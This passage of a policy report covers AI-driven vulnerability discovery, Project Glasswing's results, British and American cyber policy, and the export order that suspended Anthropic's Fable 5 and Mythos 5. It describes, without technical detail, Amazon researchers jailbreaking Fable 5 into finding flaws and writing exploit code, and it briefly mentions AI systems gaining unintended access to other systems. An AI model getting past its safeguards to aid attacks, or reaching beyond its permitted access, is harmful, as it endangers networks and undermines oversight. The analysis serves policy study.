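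This approach reaches small security teams that would never be included among 50 strategic partners. It also relies much more on identity checks and on the safeguards in the public version. In May, Anthropic thought that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. If that was right, OpenAI was taking a real risk by releasing a nearly as capable model to the public.

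The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. On 6 October Anthropic opened its own three-tier scheme, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with less blocking. Glasswing's members moved into one of the tiers.

### Finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

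Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source software projects, and six outside security firms had checked most of the flaws that people had reviewed so far.

| Stage | Open-source flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
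| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious ones. The 530 reports include some unchecked ones because some maintainers asked to receive them directly.

Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said this was partly because many maintainers were still early in the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw, and because some had probably fixed bugs without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

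Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

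Users still have to install a patch after it is released. If a patch takes two weeks to write, and organisations then take the 43 days that Verizon's study found they typically needed to finish patching, the whole process takes about two months. That is within the likely head start, but only for a flaw that software makers and users fix before any others. With thousands of flaws waiting, many will still be open when attackers have a comparable model.

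Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them, and many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. This should help, although a maintainer still has to decide whether an AI-written patch is safe to ship. The American executive order of June 2026 addresses the same sorting problem with a vulnerability clearinghouse.

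### Britain's letter to business

Most British organisations were not Glasswing partners and could only prepare for what came after it. On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, said that AISI now estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. They asked businesses to do three things:

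- discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, and rehearse the response to a serious incident;
- get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for protections against the most common attacks, and ask suppliers to do the same;
- follow NCSC advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks.

The letter repeated years of official guidance that industries had followed unevenly, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. Nick Harris, the security chief at Assured (2026), called it "sensible advice, but it's nothing new", and thought it offered little help with what would come next.

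Kendall and Jarvis had acknowledged in writing that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. There is a good case for that advice, because AISI had shown that Mythos Preview could take over weakly defended networks, and measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login make a network harder to take over even when an attacker has found an unpatched flaw. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper but has yet to face a great one. He urged organisations to use the time Anthropic and others were giving them to improve their defences.

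The letter was weak because businesses could ignore it. Only 1% of British businesses held Cyber Essentials at the time, according to City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*. Ministers then asked nearly 200 business leaders to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge with much the same contents. Although the pledge asked only for a public promise to do the basics, fewer than 15 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed firms, had signed when it launched in July. Ministers had written to every company in the index.

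### Banks and other regulated firms

Regulated firms had less freedom to ignore the warnings. In April, City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC planned to discuss Mythos the following week. They would meet through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum for the authorities and financial firms chaired by Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank's risk chief. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already summoned the heads of several large banks.

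The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury later judged in a joint statement that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk and consider it when deciding how to replace old systems that no longer receive updates. They also said firms should be able to fix many flaws quickly, including those in suppliers' products and open-source code, and recover quickly if an attack succeeds.

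The authorities said they were not introducing new expectations, but they were interpreting resilience rules that already bind these firms. A bank that does nothing therefore risks trouble with its regulator, unlike a retailer that ignores the open letter. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also wrote to operators of essential services a week after the open letter, urging them to keep investing in cyber defence.

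None of this gave a British bank access to Mythos Preview. Britain's authorities could tell banks to prepare for the model, but only Anthropic could grant access. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners.

### Scanning the government's own code

The government could act more directly on its own software. In the first of two pilots, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan public code with frontier models, working with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, excluding staff time.

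The teams built their own tools. One team passed each project through six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every line of the result. Another team ran ordinary security scanners first, had a model look for ways to combine the scanners' findings into an attack, and used a final stage to filter out false alarms.

One serious flaw affected the automation behind an important digital service. The service's code was on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes and comment on them. Anyone could post a specially written comment that the automation would run as a command, which might have let an attacker steal digital keys and alter the code. The centre says departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

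The second pilot covered more departments. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the two pilots together produced 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government has described these as more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities found and fixed. The total is a poor measure of how exposed the departments were, because the government has not published a breakdown by severity and other safeguards had already dealt with some of the first 407 findings.

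In the pilots, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre also found that, with well-designed tools, many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. How teams divided the work mattered more than which model they used, and people still had to check the results and get patches made. A department without early access to the best model can therefore do a great deal with one that anybody can buy, which lends some support to Aisle's claim about cheaper models.

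The government extended the programme on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Chapman puts the new funding at £24 million, focused on higher-risk systems. Progress on those systems may be slower. The first pilot used public code partly because teams could share it with AI companies after little extra review, and private code needs more care.

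In late November, officials took systems offline as a precaution after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. There were signs that the attackers had used AI, and Burnham ordered a review of the government's cyber defences.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

The government's plan for the wider economy, originally due by the end of 2025, took much longer. In April the security minister promised it for the summer, along with £90 million for cyber resilience. He also asked frontier AI companies to help the government build defences that could automatically find and fix flaws in critical networks (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Ministers postponed the plan in July, when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and it then missed a mid-November target, according to *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

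It finally appeared on 9 December 2026. Its more than 40 measures include a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026). Another £60 million goes to Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government and critical networks. The NCSC gets £70 million for a centre that will use AI to hunt for vulnerabilities.

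The plan again asks most businesses to act voluntarily. As Martin describes it in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, it contains no new legal duties apart from the ransomware measures. Ministers say they "will not hesitate to intervene further", but they have not explained how they would decide that voluntary measures had failed. The poor response to the pledge suggests they may have to decide soon.

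The government will consult on a more promising idea, which is to change how liability for cyber incidents is divided across the economy. If software makers had to pay for more of the damage caused by flaws in their products, they would have a stronger reason to clear the backlog.

### When the patch causes the outage

Faster patching is risky because a change that works on the maker's machines can break something on a customer's. Organisations test for this, which is one reason they install patches slowly. Anthropic advises them to shorten that testing. Assured's Harris wanted patching in near real time, but with enough control to avoid "self-inflicted outages". The British financial authorities likewise told firms to fix flaws faster while managing the operational risks of doing so.

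In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patching flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation regulator also had outages that week. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Only the agency's outage is good evidence that the rush to patch is already doing harm.

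The harm a bad patch can do also depends on who installs it. A large bank can try a patch on a few machines first and reverse it if something fails. A hospital with one ageing records system may have to either leave a known flaw unpatched or risk losing the system for a day. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon makes a similar point by quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". A defender's agent needs somebody's permission to interrupt a service, while an attacker's agent only has to find something that works.

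### Who gets protected first

Anthropic's choice of partners largely decided whose systems got attention first. All eleven named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. European agencies did not get early access.

The choice is still easy to defend on security grounds. British hospitals and councils run Microsoft software, Linux servers and Cisco equipment, so a patch for any of these protects them too if they install it. Giving access first to the organisations behind the most widely used code probably protected more people than sharing access evenly between countries would have.

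But attackers can reach more than shared software. A water company may have control software written for it alone, and a council may depend on a product whose maker closed years ago. Glasswing's partners had no particular reason to look at either. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations two months after launch.

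Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to run this work. The American government has since become involved in choosing trusted partners. Britain can ask for its hospitals and banks to be included, but it has no power to add them.

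## The American voluntary review of cyber-capable models

An executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the US government if they were training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was based on the amount of computing used to train a model rather than on what the model could do. Companies did not need permission to release their models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

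Trump's own order, signed on 2 June 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It focuses on a model's hacking capabilities, and developers can decline to take part. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two strongest models, which made it look less certain that developers would remain free to decline.

### How the order was made

Some officials had first talked about stricter oversight, which they publicly compared to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The FDA decides which medicines can be sold in America. The White House then prepared an order in May and pulled it on the 21st. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly lobbied by telephone, though the White House has not confirmed the calls, according to *No Gate, Just Sharing*, Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of CBS News reporting.

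Testing was already voluntary in the draft executive order that Politico published on 22 May, so the companies' objections shortened the review but did not make it voluntary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed order is nearly identical to the draft, and both rule out licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) identifies two notable changes. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

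### What each agency does

The order divides the work between several agencies. The most important decision is which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes that decision. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, share responsibility for the rest of the scheme. The table follows the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

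| Step | Who acts | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Set classified benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting White House officials and the Commerce Department | The agencies can set them anyway |
| Decide whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The developer need not submit its model |
| Examine a covered model for up to 30 days | The federal government, with no single agency named | The government gets no access under the order |
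| Choose the first outside users, or "trusted partners" | The developer and the government together | The developer chooses alone |
| Coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches | A Treasury-led clearinghouse, with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | The clearinghouse works without that developer |

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, who get it before the public. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a review before public release, but the government would see the model earlier than that suggests. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be taking part.

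The clearinghouse deals with the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed. It is meant to stop organisations duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones need fixing first. CISA also has to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's first list of partners included few of these organisations.

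The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines the review. Just Security argues that Trump could not have made the review compulsory on his own authority, because a licensing scheme would need either an existing law or a new one from Congress. But the clause against licensing covers only the part of the order on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's powers over exports. A developer can therefore refuse the review without breaking any rule and still face government restrictions under another law.

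### The civilian testers

The government was already testing models before Trump signed the order. CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, does the testing and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Axios reported that the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so the agreements then covered most of the leading American developers.

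CAISI's agreements are separate from the order's review, and the order does not name CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, while the commerce secretary is only consulted, through the institute's director. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, supporters of civilian testing argued during the drafting that only this approach would keep the industry's trust while giving the government an early view of new models.

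Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more than a standards institute about how states attack networks and can compare a model with secret methods. But the security agencies also have an interest in the models as customers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

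The public learns little from either arrangement. The institute's earlier agreements did not require it to publish its tests, and the order classifies the benchmarks. AISI, by contrast, has published enough for outsiders to examine its methods.

### A framework that stayed private

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework, which would set out how developers submit models and how the government protects them. The White House said it met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, and an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

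Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August officials briefed a larger group, which included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Attendance does not show that a company joined, and the government has not published a list of participants. Semafor reported that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

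Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the trained parameters private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define these capabilities or risks. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

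The framework excludes open-weight models. This makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers were unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. It matters more for an American company planning an open release, because testing before release is the government's last chance to influence the model.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will use and protects early research from exposure. But a review that late would miss a model like the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The order refers to "models under development", so the government could have asked for access earlier.

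The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know. One question, directly relevant to Britain's early access, was whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

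### Which releases changed

The clearest example of a release changed at the government's request is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out before the framework was finished. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

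OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and it followed the next day, so the review delayed general access by 13 days. It is less clear whether the review also made the model safer, because the delay may have come from useful testing or from waiting for officials to decide.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no delay in that case. Both models came before the August deadline, so neither shows how the finished framework works. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

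Less is known about what happened after August. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September resembles the trusted-partner stage in the order, but does not prove the model went through the framework. A senior official told Politico that American testing came first for every new frontier model. If that was right, the review had become routine, though the public could not see its rules or results.

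### The September accord and the task force

The administration added two more measures in the autumn, but neither made testing compulsory. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. It also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, which involved OpenAI and Anthropic models.

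Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

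The task force had started work by 16 October, with a 120-day deadline in February 2027. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Biden's order had also relied on reporting, but made it a formal duty for developers. The task force's warning may still carry weight because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, though this falls well short of a power to inspect a model or delay its release.

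### The case for a voluntary review

The administration argues that government can respond faster and learn more by working with the companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this approach with what it calls Biden's "top-down" regulation. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, IAPP reported.

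Speed is a fairly strong argument for the voluntary review. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the agencies had a framework two months later. Congress would probably have taken much longer to agree on a definition of a dangerous model, and the definition might have been out of date by the time it took effect. The agencies can change a classified benchmark whenever models improve, without going back to Congress.

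Cooperation can also improve the testing, because a developer that wants the review to succeed is more likely to explain how its model works and help testers get the most out of it. By not requiring a general licence, the government also spares smaller companies a process designed for the three or four developers whose models are most likely to need it.

This approach depends on developers genuinely consenting to it. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the order had in practice created involuntary approval before release, citing the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So did Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who expected something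 "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for approval and launched the day after it came. It is less clear that the term fits the whole system. A licensing authority normally has to approve every product in its field, but here the government has publicly intervened in a few releases and reportedly leaves many less advanced models alone.

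### Too weak and too strong

Other critics think the review is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

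Staffing is another concern. The order relies on the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme launched in December 2025, for more cyber specialists, but the scheme had hired only ten people by late May, according to Defense One (2026). This suggests the government may struggle to recruit quickly. It is weaker evidence of a problem with the testing itself, because the NSA and CAISI have their own staff, and a small expert team may be enough to review a few models a year.

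The complaints about weakness and overreach both have some truth, though they seem to contradict each other. Officials cannot stop a release under the order, but export law gives them considerable power over American developers. The government can therefore get its way in an individual case without having to explain what standard it applied.

This arrangement could easily become unfair. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or approves one company's model while holding back a rival's. Outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism because the rules for choosing trusted partners are private.

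A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret is that foreign intelligence services could learn from published tests what the United States considers dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the procedure without revealing any test questions, including how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. Fortune (2026) quotes an objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

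### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would put testing on a legal footing:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would move oversight of frontier models into a federal framework under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that AI governance belongs with civilians.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would set out rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.
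- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of some AI systems before deployment, but its main concern is discrimination, so it would do little about hacking.

The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problem. The center wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. This would give the government a clearer power than it has now and the developer a clearer way to contest its use.

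A law would also last longer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", as Biden's reporting duty was. But legislation brings its own disputes. One bipartisan draft released in June would create federal rules while temporarily overriding some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. Supporters of California's and New York's frontier-model laws could therefore lose existing protections in exchange for federal ones that are still being negotiated.

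Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Trump chose another voluntary agreement in September, even after the summer's incidents, so he looks unlikely to sign a compulsory testing law for now.

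## The American order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. The order lasted eighteen days. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

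### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that Anthropic had deliberately set to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The US government, AISI and several private firms had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

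Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

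Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That evening the company asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported, and by midnight both models were offline worldwide. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the two sides kept talking almost daily. Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

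### What changed in eighteen days

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one new safeguard and several promises to the government. The safeguard is a classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that ordinary programmers make while coding and debugging.

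CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, because if the old safeguards were already that good, Anthropic could perhaps have improved them while the model stayed on sale. But only Anthropic's account of the researchers' findings is public, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

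Anthropic also ran Amazon's examples on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If those tests are right, the new classifier did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used other models. The 99% figure also covers only one technique. Security experts quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) expected a fix to take weeks and saw no guarantee against new bypasses.

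Anthropic's promises may have mattered more. It offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also said appropriate safeguards were now in place, but it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

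The order in which the models came back online supports this reading. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, yet Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design, came back first. The government seems to have relied on knowing who would use Mythos 5.

### How a private letter can restrict a product

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology American companies need a licence to export. It normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can act faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export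 Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging technology provision before.

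If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer who is in the state on a work visa, American law can treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada, even though the technology never leaves the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but most other people do, wherever they are.

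### Why Americans lost access too

The order's terms allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship. Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents and restored access gradually, but it couldn't do that on a Friday evening for a product used worldwide. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, so the only safe way to obey was to turn both models off for everyone.

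Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, was one of the customers affected. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The table shows how the order applies to them and to three other kinds of employee such a company might have.

| Employee | Did the order require a licence? | Could they use Fable 5 during the shutdown? |
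|---|---|---|
| American citizen in San Jose | No | No |
| Canadian working from Canada | Yes, as an export | No |
| Canadian in San Jose on a work visa | Yes, as a deemed export | No |
| Canadian in San Jose with permanent residence | No | No |

Legion would still have had problems even if Anthropic had found a way to readmit Americans. A company with both American and foreign staff has to control indirect use as well as logins, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If an American at Legion had set up a tool that automatically sent all new code to Fable 5 for checking, a Canadian colleague who submitted code would be using the model without opening it. Legion would have to find that connection, then either block it or send the code to another model.

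Legion sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the case rests partly on a contractual right to use Fable 5, which Legion says was integral to its platform.

The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using the models to improve security. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. AISI, one of the few outside bodies able to study the safety problem the order was meant to address, lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

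### The government's reasons

Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. This fear was reasonable, because Anthropic itself had attributed the 2025 espionage campaign, in which attackers used Claude, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

It is a much weaker reason for shutting out Canadian programmers and British government scientists. Including them would not have stopped spies who could evade a ban on Chinese and Russian users by lying about where they come from, because spies can pretend to be American as easily as Canadian. The order would have stopped such people only because Anthropic shut out Americans too, which the order did not require.

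Sacks gave a more direct reason, saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later faced questions in Congress about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the praise for Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic attributes to CAISI. Publishing even a short summary of the evaluation would help resolve the discrepancy.

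Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On the day officials let Mythos 5 return, they also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, though they did so by request, without the criminal penalties that backed the order to Anthropic.

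### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the standard behind it. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". No developer knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and if a narrow one justifies a recall, probably every model on the market should be recalled.

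This argument is strong if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says. But a narrow jailbreak is more concerning in Fable 5 than in a weaker model, because Fable 5's safeguards restrict more dangerous capabilities and the next technique might expose more of them. The government could therefore have had a standard that covered Fable 5 but not most other models. It never stated one, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell whether it did.

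Anthropic has since proposed a way to judge such cases, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

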